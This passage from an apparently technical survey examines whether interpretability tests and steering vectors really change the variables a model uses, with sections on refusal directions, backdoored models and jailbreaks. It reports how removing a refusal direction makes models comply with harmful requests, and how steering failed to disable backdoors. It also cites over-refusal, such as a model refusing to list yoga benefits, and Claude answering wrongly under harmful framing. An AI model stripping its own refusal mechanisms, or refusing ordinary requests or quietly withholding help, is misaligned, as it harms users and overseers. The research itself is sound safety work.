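The theorem guarantees that such a function exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. So Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to act as *φ* and compared them with linear maps. On the matching-pairs task, the linear maps reproduced an earlier finding that IIA falls in the third layer of a small network. With the non-linear maps, IIA was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network stored the variables. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even on a network with random weights.

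Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in language models from the Pythia family, which was released with copies from many stages of training. They used versions with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was name completion, and the variable was the order in which the two names appeared. With a non-linear map, untrained models of every size reached an IIA of nearly 100%, although they could not do the task. The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

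The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had an IIA close to 100% both before and after that point. The IIA of linear maps followed the model's actual performance much more closely and came near 100% only at the end of training.

An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object in the matching-pairs task was harder to fit, and stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for it.

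This kind of false result can make a safety edit that worked look like it failed. Suppose training has removed the variable that represents which answer a user endorses. A flexible map might still find a successful swap for it, because the user's message affects the model's state in some way. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the edit had only hidden the variable.

### Linear maps, new inputs and assumptions about encoding

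An obvious fix is to allow only linear maps. A linear map uses the same directions for every input, so it cannot choose a convenient state for each pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that researchers had not yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly and uses. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols non-linearly. If a safety edit left a variable stored this way, a linear swap would fail, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the edit had removed the variable.

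Testing on new inputs also helps if they differ enough from the training inputs. The maps that gave untrained Pythia models near-perfect scores also worked on test sentences outside the training data. But when Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, IIA was low. The map had apparently learned what to do with particular names. The linear directions that Wu and colleagues learned on an untrained version of Alpaca also stopped working when the answer words changed.

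Sutter and colleagues conclude that a swap result means little without some assumption about how the network encodes information. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the variable is encoded linearly. Otherwise, the experimenter has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled way to do that. Researchers who train probes argued about the same tradeoff for years without settling it. I think it is most useful to report how IIA changes as the map becomes more complex. In the Pythia experiment, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, which a single score from the eight-layer map would not have shown.

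### More than one explanation can fit

Even with a restricted map, a high IIA doesn't show that an explanation is unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced each network's behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Swaps didn't identify a unique explanation either, because several algorithms fitted the same network and one algorithm could fit several different subspaces.

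Swaps can still rule out explanations that erasure cannot. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two units, *A* and *B*, both copy an input *X* that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting one unit alone to 0 never changes the output, whichever unit it is, so *A* by itself seems to explain the behavior, and so does *B*. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

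If the base input is 0 and the source input is 1, copying only *A* changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation that only *B* matters. Copying only *B* likewise rules out the explanation that only *A* matters. In the other direction, with a base of 1 and a source of 0, copying either unit alone changes nothing, because the other is still 1. If an output of 1 is the harmful behavior, an edit that removes only *A* will not stop it.

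In this example, the swaps that will distinguish the explanations are obvious from the start. In a large network, the backup pathway may be active only in some contexts, and finding the right swaps is an open problem. The paper therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

### Testing against random networks

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. To make a point about statistics, they used a standard analysis that made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and as a result some brain regions seemed to respond. Methods for studying neural networks can produce similar results on networks with random weights.

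*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the whole analysis again on random versions of the network. If *B* is the number of random versions and *k* is how many of them score at least as high as the real one, then

*p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)*

A small *p* means that random networks rarely score as high as the trained one. With 20 random versions, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If all 20 matched the trained network's score, *p* would be 1. Sutter's results suggest this might happen with an eight-layer map.

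The paper tries this on probes rather than swaps. Probes on every layer of BERT beat chance at predicting whether a film review was positive, but the test could not distinguish any layer from 100 randomly initialized copies. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information is already in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

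Besides randomizing the whole network, an experimenter can randomize a single block of layers, rotate the states at random, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy. Each control tests a different alternative explanation. For example, if a result also appears after randomizing one block, it doesn't depend on what that block learned. Beating a random network is only a minimal requirement, because it doesn't rule out other explanations of the trained network.

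### Controls for a swap test

These results call for four controls, none of which catches everything:

| Control | Failure it catches | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, with a change of equal size | Any disturbance that large changes the output | A hidden pathway that training found |
| Randomly initialized network | The map computes the answer itself | A map that exploits unnatural states of the trained network |
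| Unseen names and templates | The map has memorized particular inputs | A dormant direction that works on all inputs |
| Restricted map | The map chooses a convenient state for each swap | A variable that the network stores non-linearly |

The size of the change matters because, in a space of 1,024 dimensions, a random direction typically captures only about 1/32 of the length of the difference between two states. An ordinary swap along a random direction would barely move the state, so almost any learned direction would look better. The experimenter should scale the random change until it is as long as the real one.

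The random-network control tests whether the same search for a map would also succeed on a random network, so researchers have to train a new map on each one. Reusing the map from the trained model would show only that this map doesn't transfer.

To test an edit, the experimenter should choose the type of map before looking at the results and train it separately on the original and edited models, with the same amount of data for each. If they try more complex maps on the edited model until one works, they may appear to find a variable that the edit removed.

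## Steering vectors and whether they write the value the model uses

Suppose a developer adds a steering vector to the sycophantic model and the model stops agreeing with users. The vector may have overwritten the variable that records which answer the user endorses, so that later layers compute from a new value. Or it may have left the variable unchanged and pushed those layers toward other words. To distinguish these cases, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task in which one can calculate the consequences of a changed value in advance (*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*).

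### A task with a known next step

The model reads a starting state and a list of moves, then writes down the state after each move. Each state has a visible part and a hidden bit. The visible part depends only on which moves have occurred, while the hidden bit also depends on their order.

One version of the task uses quaternions, a number system in which *i × j = k* but *j × i = −k*. The eight states are 1, *i*, *j*, *k* and their negatives. The sign is the hidden bit and the rest is the visible part. Each move multiplies the current state from the left. The model's input uses arbitrary letters instead of these symbols. A second version uses the eight rotations and reflections of a square, which update the hidden bit by a different rule.

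If the current state is *k* and the next move is *i*, the next state is *i × k = −j*. If an edit changes the stored state to *−k*, the same move leads to *i × (−k) = j*, with a plus sign. If the next move is *j* instead, the edited state leads to *j × (−k) = −i*, with a minus sign. An edit that only makes the model more likely to write a plus sign would give the right sign for the first move and the wrong sign for the second.

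### Editing the hidden bit

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the running states. In the test they gave it a correct list of states up to some point, then changed the residual stream at layer 12 on the token that records the current hidden bit. The text still showed the old value. The edit was

*h′ = h + PPᵀ(μ_new − μ_old)*

where *μ_old* is the average activation for the current state and *μ_new* is the average for the state with the opposite hidden bit. This is a subspace swap with averages in place of two individual runs. The 16 directions in *P* came from differences between averages, so no training had selected them for a large effect.

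The next hidden bit followed the edited state in 80% of cases with quaternions and 91% with the square. With edits of the same rank in random directions or at right angles to *P*, it did so in about 2% of cases. Replacing the whole state at that token worked no better than the subspace edit, so there is no sign here of the inflated effects DAS can produce.

Two controls tested whether the edit supplied a state or an answer. In the move-swap control, the researchers kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move. Predictions matched the actual move more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points with quaternions and 68 with the square. In the conflicting-continuation control, they copied in the state from a real run that had the desired hidden bit but went on to a different next value. If the copied state had carried that run's next value, the model should have predicted it.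 The model followed the current move in 80% of cases with quaternions and 90% with the square, and followed the other run's continuation in the rest.

A hidden bit has only two values, so in both versions, applying a move to the edited state gives the same result as applying it to the old state and then inverting the bit. These tests therefore can't distinguish the two processes. But in either case, the model combines the edited value with whichever move comes next, which a fixed push toward one answer could not do.

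The training on running states was essential. The original model and one that Shih and colleagues fine-tuned only on final answers stayed at chance in the same test. A probe could still read the hidden bit perfectly from the edited token in all three models, as expected, because the token in the text is the hidden bit. The main result held in Mistral-7B, where the next value followed the edited state in 93% and 94% of cases.

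When the Qwen model wrote its own list of states, the edit changed the next hidden bit as predicted in 66% of cases with quaternions and 90% with the square. The final answers followed the edit in 72% and 85% of cases, respectively. Once the model has written one altered state, it can read that state from the text, which makes the edit's persistence less impressive.

### Function vectors

Shih and colleagues then asked whether ordinary steering works the same way. They chose function vectors, which researchers build from attention head outputs. For English-to-Spanish translation, a prompt lists ten English words with their translations and ends with a new English word. A shuffled version pairs the same words wrongly, for example "dog" with "gato", so the examples no longer demonstrate the task. The researchers find the heads whose usual outputs do most to restore the right answer when copied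 into shuffled prompts. They then average those heads' outputs at the last token over 45 correct prompts and project the result into the residual stream to get the function vector.

A similar vector for the quaternion task produced the intended next state in 64% of held-out cases, not far below the 80% for the hidden-bit edit. But the two interventions changed the model's state quite differently. The typical cosine between their changes was 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace where the researchers had found the hidden bit. The vector does not write directly to that variable, though it might still reach it indirectly in later layers.

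Translation has no hidden bit with a known update rule, so the researchers ran a weaker test. If a function vector recreates the state the model normally reaches when it does the task, then copying that state from a correct prompt into the shuffled one should work, and so should a function vector of natural size. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B on translation, each with 64 new prompts. As a reference, they copied the last token's state from the correct prompt at every layer from the chosen one onward. The scores below are shares of the resulting improvement in the log odds of the right answer.

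| Change to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's state, all remaining layers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct prompt's state, one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Function vector, working strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Natural difference, stretched to working strength | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Function vector for another task, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
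| Random direction, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The "natural size" is the distance between the states on the correct and shuffled prompts. At working strength, the function vectors were 77 times the typical natural size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. In Qwen, the reference patch multiplied the odds of the right answer over an alternative by about 82 on average, the full-strength vector by 11, and the single-layer copy by 1.06.

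The vectors changed the answer at a site where copying the model's own state did almost nothing. As with learned directions, this is not evidence that the model uses that site for the task. The last four rows show that a large push is not enough by itself in Llama, where only the right function vector helped. In Qwen, a vector for a different task did slightly better than the right one.

The vector's effect also continued to depend on the vector itself beyond the layer where it was added. Shih and colleagues added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, which left in place whatever the layers in between had computed from it. If those layers had already turned it into a lasting record of the task, the effect should have survived. In all fourteen cases they tried, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, at around layer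 18 or beyond.

These results come from one task and one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there, so the difference between Qwen and Llama may come from the tasks rather than the models. The single-layer copy also changed only the last token. The earlier tokens still held the shuffled examples, and the model may represent the task at those tokens, across several positions, or only in later layers. The experiment rules out one explanation of how the vectors work but doesn't show what they do.

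### Changing what the answer labels mean

A function vector might still supply a more abstract signal, such as one for "the correct answer". To test this, the researchers gave the model two arbitrary labels, told it which one stood for the correct answer, and then reversed the assignment. An abstract signal should favor whichever label stood for the correct answer.

Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of the pairs and Llama on 70%. Steering pushed Qwen toward the second label whichever label was correct. It lowered the log odds of the first label by 1.41 when that label was correct and by 0.78 when it was wrong. In Llama, steering had almost no effect when the first label was correct, but pushed toward the first label by 0.48 when the second was correct. At least part of the vectors' effect was therefore tied to particular output words.

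A developer could vary the next step in the sycophancy example too. Suppose a vector is supposed to change the capital the user endorses from Sydney to Melbourne, and the steered model says "Melbourne". The developer then asks which Australian state the capital is in. A model that computes from the new value should say Victoria. If the vector only makes the word "Melbourne" more likely, the developer has no reason to expect that answer.

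### Different vectors with the same effect

Successful steering also does not show which direction produced the effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) starts from the approximation that adding *αv* to a state changes the output scores by *αJv*, where the matrix *J* gives the rate at which each score changes with each activation. If a nonzero vector *v₀* has no effect on the scores, so that *Jv₀* = 0, then *v + v₀* steers exactly as well as *v*. The same is true if *v₀* is replaced by any multiple of itself, so infinitely many vectors steer equally well.

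This matters most when a developer removes the direction of a vector that works when added. Suppose a state consists of two numbers and the output equals the second. Adding either (0, 1) or (5, 1) raises the output by 1. For the state (2, 3), the output is 3. Removing the direction of (0, 1) leaves (2, 0), which reduces the output to 0 and removes the behavior. Removing the direction of (5, 1) leaves (−0.5, 2.5), which only reduces the output to 2.5, even though adding either vector has the same effect on the output.

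The proof supports a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. *J* changes from prompt to prompt, and the two vectors would be equivalent in general only if *v₀* had no effect under any *J*. The proof also holds only for pushes small enough for the linear approximation to be accurate, and the function vectors above may well be too large.

Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore also ran experiments on five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in two chat models. Adding a random direction at right angles to the steering vector changed the measured trait by about 0.12 standard deviations on average, less than the 0.2 they treat as negligible. This is unsurprising because the altered vector still contains all of the original, and adding a random direction seldom has much effect.

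They also compared vectors from two methods, the usual difference between averages and the direction along which the activations varied most. In Llama, the two sentiment vectors were 123° apart, but the resulting texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This result is hard to interpret. The direction of greatest variation has no natural sign, so its opposite was an equally valid choice, and two vectors that both did very little would also produce similar texts. Comparing each vector's texts with those from the unsteered model would show whether the vectors had much effect.

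Hewitt found that a vector's effect can also change with its strength. To interpret a steering result, one needs to know the vector's direction and strength, and how both compare with the model's natural states.

### Steering against backdoors

Backdoored models provide a more practical test. They behave normally until a trigger, such as a certain phrase, appears in the prompt. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 such models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has removed the direction for refusal. Most come from individual users, who could have added a backdoor when they altered the weights.

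Their first direction came from six questions that Anthropic had used to build probes for detecting sleeper agents, models with this kind of hidden behavior. In a November 2026 post, they report that steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better.

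The backdoor may not use the probe direction. The trigger direction comes from the cause of the behavior, which may be why it did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor would not normally know the trigger. Someone who did know it could also swap states between prompts with and without the trigger to check whether the direction carries what the model responds to.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Strong steering may therefore seem to have disabled a backdoor cleanly when it has made the model worse at writing in general.

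### Failed steering and successful swaps

Steering can succeed without changing the variable a model uses, and it can also fail when the model does use the variable being steered. Failures are common. *Steering off Course* tested function vectors and two other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, and many of the models showed no improvement or got worse.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tried steering and swaps in the same model. Qwen3.5-4B solved puzzles with several candidate answers and wrote out its reasoning, which often mentioned wrong candidates along the way. Just before the first wrong candidate, a probe could identify which name was coming in 97% of cases. A probe for the final answer, trained at the same positions, scored 22%, close to chance. (In a different model on ordinary exam questions, the final answer was easier to read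 than the next mention.)

The researchers then steered the model at layer 20 by pushing its state along the gradient of the probe's score, which is the direction in which a small change would most increase the score for another candidate. The push was 0.4 times as long as the state. It changed none of 400 answers when applied at the point where the model gives its answer, and it changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases when applied just before mentions of wrong candidates.

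Next they replaced the whole layer-20 state before a mention of one candidate with the state before a mention of another, taken from the same piece of reasoning. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time. It did so 8.6% of the time when the replacement came from a random position, and 0.3% of the time when they added noise of the same size instead. When the replacement came from another mention of the original candidate, the model still named that candidate 98% of the time.

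The swap shows that the layer-20 state affects which candidate the model names, although the steering result alone might have suggested that it had little effect. Han and colleagues are more cautious about comparing the two results. They had decided beforehand to treat the whole steering test as uninterpretable if steering could not change the answers at all, and they did so. Steering may have failed because the probe missed part of what the model uses, because the model stores the candidate non-linearly, or because the push produced an unnatural state. They did not test any of these explanations.

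The swap result is also less surprising than it looks, because the state just before a word has to contain whatever later layers need to produce that word. The result applies only to the next mention. The final answer changed in 0.5% of swapped cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found a similar gap over the course of training. The study tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training checkpoints and on four kinds of task. A probe could read the target variable almost perfectly in every model from the first checkpoint, at step 1,000. But steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it moved the output the wrong way. The only improvement was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had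 disappeared by step 16,000.

Xun describes this as variables becoming readable before they become causal. The claim that they become readable is well supported. But steering had no reliable benefit even at the end of training, so the experiment does not really show the variables becoming causal along that direction. By then the 12-billion-parameter model's own output scores separated right from wrong answers quite well, at 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The information must therefore have reached the output in a way that a push along the probe's direction could not imitate.

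Xun used only steering. Whole-state swaps at the same sites would have helped to show whether the problem was the site or the direction. The measurements were also too coarse to detect small effects in the larger models. In the two largest, the noise was greater than the largest effect in the whole study.

### Steering only where a swap has worked

Xun suggests choosing directions for their causal effect instead of their readability. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* describes a way to do this by steering only inside a subspace trained to pass a swap test.

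The researcher lists the answers that a variable can produce and states how a swap should change them. For a multiple-choice question, the variable might be the position of the correct option. If the base question has options labeled X, C, P and A, and the source question's correct option is the fourth, the model should answer A after the swap. The method learns a subspace in which swaps produce the expected answers, which it takes from the model.

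A second component, the controller, then replaces the source input. The researcher requests a set of probabilities for the listed answers, and the controller calculates a change within the subspace:

*z = G × (requested log odds − current log odds)*

where *G* is a learned matrix. If the model already gives the requested probabilities, *z* is zero. The method also limits the length of *z* to roughly the largest changes that real swaps produce at the same site. By comparison, Shih and colleagues' function vectors were tens of times longer than the natural difference.

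Gemma-2-2B gave the requested answer to multiple-choice questions 94.8% of the time. The same kind of controller achieved 81.7% in a subspace found by DAS and 34.2% in a random one. It could also produce mixtures that no prompt in the data had produced, such as an even split between two answers.

The method did less well on two-digit addition, where the variable was whether to carry a one. The controller succeeded 63.7% of the time, but swaps from real prompts succeeded only 50.8% of the time, which is chance. As before, it is a warning sign when steering works and a swap does not. The subspace and the controller were also trained together in these experiments, so the search for something steerable partly shaped the subspace. The paper acknowledges that passing the swap test does not guarantee that the subspace is the right one.

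The multiple-choice subspace does better than the function vectors did when the labels change. It was trained on questions with capital letters, but it transferred the position of the answer every time when both questions used lowercase letters. Swaps from a source question with digits succeeded on more than 92% of pairs, but swaps into a base question with digits succeeded less than half the time, although the model answered 95% of such questions correctly without a swap. The model evidently relies on more than this subspace for those questions, so an edit confined to the subspace would probably often fail.

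## Refusal edits: judging a request harmful and deciding to refuse it

In the bread and bomb example, the state copied from the bomb request may have made the model judge the bread request harmful, or it may have made the model decide to refuse without changing its judgment of the request. Harmfulness and refusal usually occur together, so an edit aimed at one can easily change the other instead. Refusal is also the main safety behavior for which researchers have separated a target variable from its correlate.

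### From one direction to several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that in each of 13 open chat models, a single direction controlled refusal. Removing it made the models answer many harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

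The model may have given that answer because it judged yoga to be dangerous, or it may have started to refuse and then produced a reason to fit the refusal. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger". Their method could not settle this because they used the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The models refused most of the harmful requests and answered most of the harmless ones, so that difference contains both the judgment of harm and the decision to refuse.

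Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions using gradient descent. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five directions at right angles to each other, and mixtures of the directions in a set generally controlled refusal too.

Directions at right angles can still affect each other. When the researchers removed one, another became weaker in the residual stream of later layers, presumably because those layers compute one partly from the other. They therefore applied a stricter test, in which removing either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer, and found several directions that passed. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together suppressed refusal more than removing the original direction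 did.

Like DAS, a search that rewards a large effect can find routes the model doesn't normally use. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that text alone can change the model's activation along one of their new directions. Some added strings greatly reduced this activation, and the model then complied with 36% of harmful requests, about as many as when the researchers removed the direction. But the researchers had also selected these strings for making the model comply, so the strings may have worked partly in other ways.

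*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unclear requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each kind has its own direction, and the safety-related directions are closer to each other than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them has a similar effect on how often the model refuses. According to the paper, this is because all the directions share a core of features, while other features mostly affect the style of the refusal. An edit that works along one direction may therefore leave others in place. This could explain why refusals returned in the models that Glass and colleagues fine-tuned, even though the original direction stayed weak.

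### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Separating the two variables takes requests on which they differ. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused, along with the usual cases of harmful requests it refused and harmless ones it answered. They then compared the model's internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn.

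At the end of the instruction, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the prompt they grouped by whether the model refused. A harmful request that the model answered was therefore close to other harmful requests at the first position and to harmless ones at the second. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second.

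Steering along either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate can't distinguish them. In a post about the same work, the researchers distinguish them by adding a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to a harmless request and telling the model to answer "No" or "Certainly". The answer should change to "Certainly" if steering changes the model's judgment, but stay "No" if it only promotes refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

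The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing than the one for the refusal direction. The researchers told a reader who asked that the refusal direction seems to promote the words models use to refuse. "No" may be one of those words, in which case the direction could produce a "No" even if it had also changed the judgment.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), a study of reasoning models, avoids this ambiguity because a refusal and a judgment of harmlessness look different in the text. On a classification task, steering away from compliance led to "I cannot assist", while steering away from perceived harmfulness led to "it is safe".

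### When an edit changes only one of them

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. It may have misjudged the request as harmful, or judged it harmless and refused anyway, which Zhao and colleagues found can happen. Correcting the judgment would help only if the model had misjudged the request. Weakening the refusal direction could stop the refusal in both cases, but it would also weaken refusals of dangerous requests.

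*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) reports that adding a refusal vector to strengthen refusal increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts alike. The vector makes the model refuse, so something else has to determine when it should. The proposed method adds the vector only when the model's activations match a pattern typical of harmful prompts. In all seven models tested, this increased refusals of harmful prompts and left refusals of harmless ones largely unchanged.

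Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also seems to affect its refusals more than its judgment of harm. When Zhao and colleagues trained models this way, the internal harmfulness signal barely changed. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, reduced the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, a detector the researchers built from Qwen2's harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

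The detector shows that the information survives an attack, but not that the model still uses it. A swap in the fine-tuned model could test this. The experimenter would copy the state at the end of a harmful instruction into a run on a harmless one, once with the request alone and once with the question about harm added. If the answer about harm changes but the model still complies with the request, the judgment still affects the model's answers but no longer leads to refusal. A swap with no effect would be weaker evidence, because later tokens can attend directly to the rest of the instruction.

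*HARC* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together, so that the model is more likely to refuse harmful requests. The paper also reports that jailbreaks suppress both directions before the model begins its answer. If so, the harmfulness signal is not always as robust as Zhao and colleagues' results suggest.

### Circuits that carry the steering effect

Different refusal vectors might have similar effects because they act through the same later parts of the network. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering*, tested this by adapting activation patching to whole responses. Ordinary patching compares two prompts and examines a single output token. Here the prompt is the same in both runs, and only the steering differs. Their method has four steps:

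1. The model writes a response with steering.
2. The researchers run the model on the prompt and this response twice, with and without steering, so that both runs have the same text at every position.
3. Wherever the two runs predict different next tokens, they use EAP-IG to estimate how much each connection moves the prediction toward the steered token.
4. They average these estimates across positions and responses, then build a circuit from the most important connections.

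They also repeat the process with the unsteered response as the text. To test a circuit, they steer the model but hold every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. The score is

*faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_unsteered)/(m_steered − m_unsteered)*

where *m* is the model's score for the steered token minus its score for the unsteered one. If *m* is −4 without steering, 6 with steering and 4.5 with only the circuit steered, faithfulness is 8.5/10, or 85%. In three models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, circuits containing 8% to 11% of the connections reached this level. The connections outside the circuits had almost no effect.

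The researchers then compared three ways of making a vector in two of the models. One takes the difference between average activations, one trains the vector on example responses, and one trains it to favor one response over another. The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42. But a larger circuit for one vector contained about 90% or more of the connections in a smaller circuit for another. Each vector also worked well through the circuits found for the other two. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

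Attention scores determine how much information a token takes from each earlier token, while value vectors determine what that information is. When Cheng and colleagues froze all the scores at their unsteered values, steering lost an average of 8.83% of its effect. Freezing the value vectors removed 64% of the effect. Steering therefore seems to change mainly the information that attention passes on, and much less which tokens it comes from.

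The researchers could also set about 85% of a vector's numbers to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama and still keep most of its effect. The remaining numbers overlapped across the three kinds of vector more than chance would predict.

These findings show that different vectors, added at the same layer, affect refusal through much the same circuit, but not that they change the same variable. A harmfulness vector and a refusal vector might share most of a circuit because both lead to the same refusal words. When Cheng and colleagues translated the vectors' effects on individual attention heads into words, they found some related to harm and some to refusal, such as "malignant" and "forbidden". They studied only refusal, so part of the circuit may also carry other kinds of steering.

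The circuits also don't show how the model refuses without steering, because they come from the difference between steered and unsteered runs on the same prompt. To check whether the unsteered model refuses through the same circuits, one could swap its states between harmful and harmless requests, using only the connections in each circuit.

### Which components write the refusal direction

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) examines which attention and MLP components before the steering layer write the refusal direction into the residual stream. In four models, intervening on 28% to 48% of these components had 88% to 101% of the effect of intervening on the residual stream itself.

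When the intervention was applied only to components outside the main set, Gemma gave harmful answers to just 1.6% of harmful requests and Phi-4-mini to 3.3%. The rates were 17.8% in Mistral Small and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B, so part of the refusal signal in those two models comes from outside the main set. An edit confined to the main set would leave that part in place.

Attention components made the largest individual contributions to the direction, while a few MLPs in Qwen contributed in the opposite direction. Keeping about half the dimensions of the residual stream preserved 86% to 99% of the effect. This is less sparse than Cheng and colleagues' vectors, but Siu and colleagues kept the dimensions with the largest values in the direction, whereas Cheng and colleagues kept those with the greatest estimated effect on the output.

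The sparse edit also did less damage in Phi-4-mini. It lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 2.0 points, while removing the direction from every earlier component lowered it by 22.4. The two edits had nearly the same effect on refusal, so much of what the full edit removed from this model was useful for other tasks and not needed for refusal.

### Wrong answers under a harmful framing

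A model can also withhold help without openly refusing. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They present the work as preliminary, but they test several explanations for the drop.

The harmful statement might have changed which answer the model represents as true. To check this, the researchers measured a feature that is normally active on correct answers. (Features here are components of the model's activity found by a method similar to a sparse autoencoder.) In 93% of cases, the feature was still more active on the correct answer than on the wrong one.

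The attention heads that normally retrieve the answer often attended more to the wrong answer than to the correct one, so the interference happened at or before the attention step. If the model had selected the correct answer and reversed it at a late stage, these heads should still have attended mainly to the correct one.

The third explanation was that refusal features interfere with those heads. Suppressing one feature, which is normally active when the model detects harm and offers a safer alternative, restored accuracy to 93% and shifted attention back toward the correct answers. Suppressing it only where some middle-layer heads compute their queries, which help determine attention scores, worked just as well.

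This feature interacted with features that detect harmful phrases, and together they lowered attention. Their interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The feature had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" feature. So harm detection and refusal appear to be separate parts of the mechanism here too, but they have to act together.

Changing harm detection gave less consistent results. Reducing it on the correct answer did not reliably restore accuracy, but increasing it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests that harm detection may be spread over more layers and features than refusal, so an edit to a single harm feature could leave much of the model's harm detection unchanged.

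An accuracy of 48.1% is also close to guessing. A model that consistently chose wrong answers would score near zero, so this result fits a disrupted selection process better than a strategy of answering wrongly.

Here the effect depends on attention scores, which hardly mattered in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The models and behaviors differ, so the two results don't conflict. They suggest that a circuit for steering open refusals may not explain other ways a model withholds help.

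### Different edits with the same result

A developer can also increase refusals by setting chosen rows of the weight matrices to zero, which removes those rows' outputs. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing the rows. Its two main methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, estimate how much each row contributes to the model's output. The researchers used them to find rows that contributed more to compliance on harmful requests than on similar harmless ones.

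In Llama-3.1-8B, removing these rows raised refusals of requests involving hate or crime to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. When the researchers instead removed the same number of random rows from each layer, the model refused 26% of the crime requests, compared with 93% for the chosen rows, so the effect depended on which rows were removed within each layer, not just on which layers were edited.

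Yet the two methods chose mostly different rows. Only 3% to 6% of the rows that either method ranked in its top 1% were on both lists, and both sets still produced refusals. Eswar and colleagues conclude that the rows are sufficient and specific but do not claim that they are necessary. Either edit could work without changing most of the rows that the other removes.

They also found that a method can choose the same rows every time and still choose badly. Ranking rows by average activity gave almost the same order with 8 calibration texts as with 128. But when they used this ranking to choose rows for the refusal edit, refusals of hateful requests fell from 49% to 12%.

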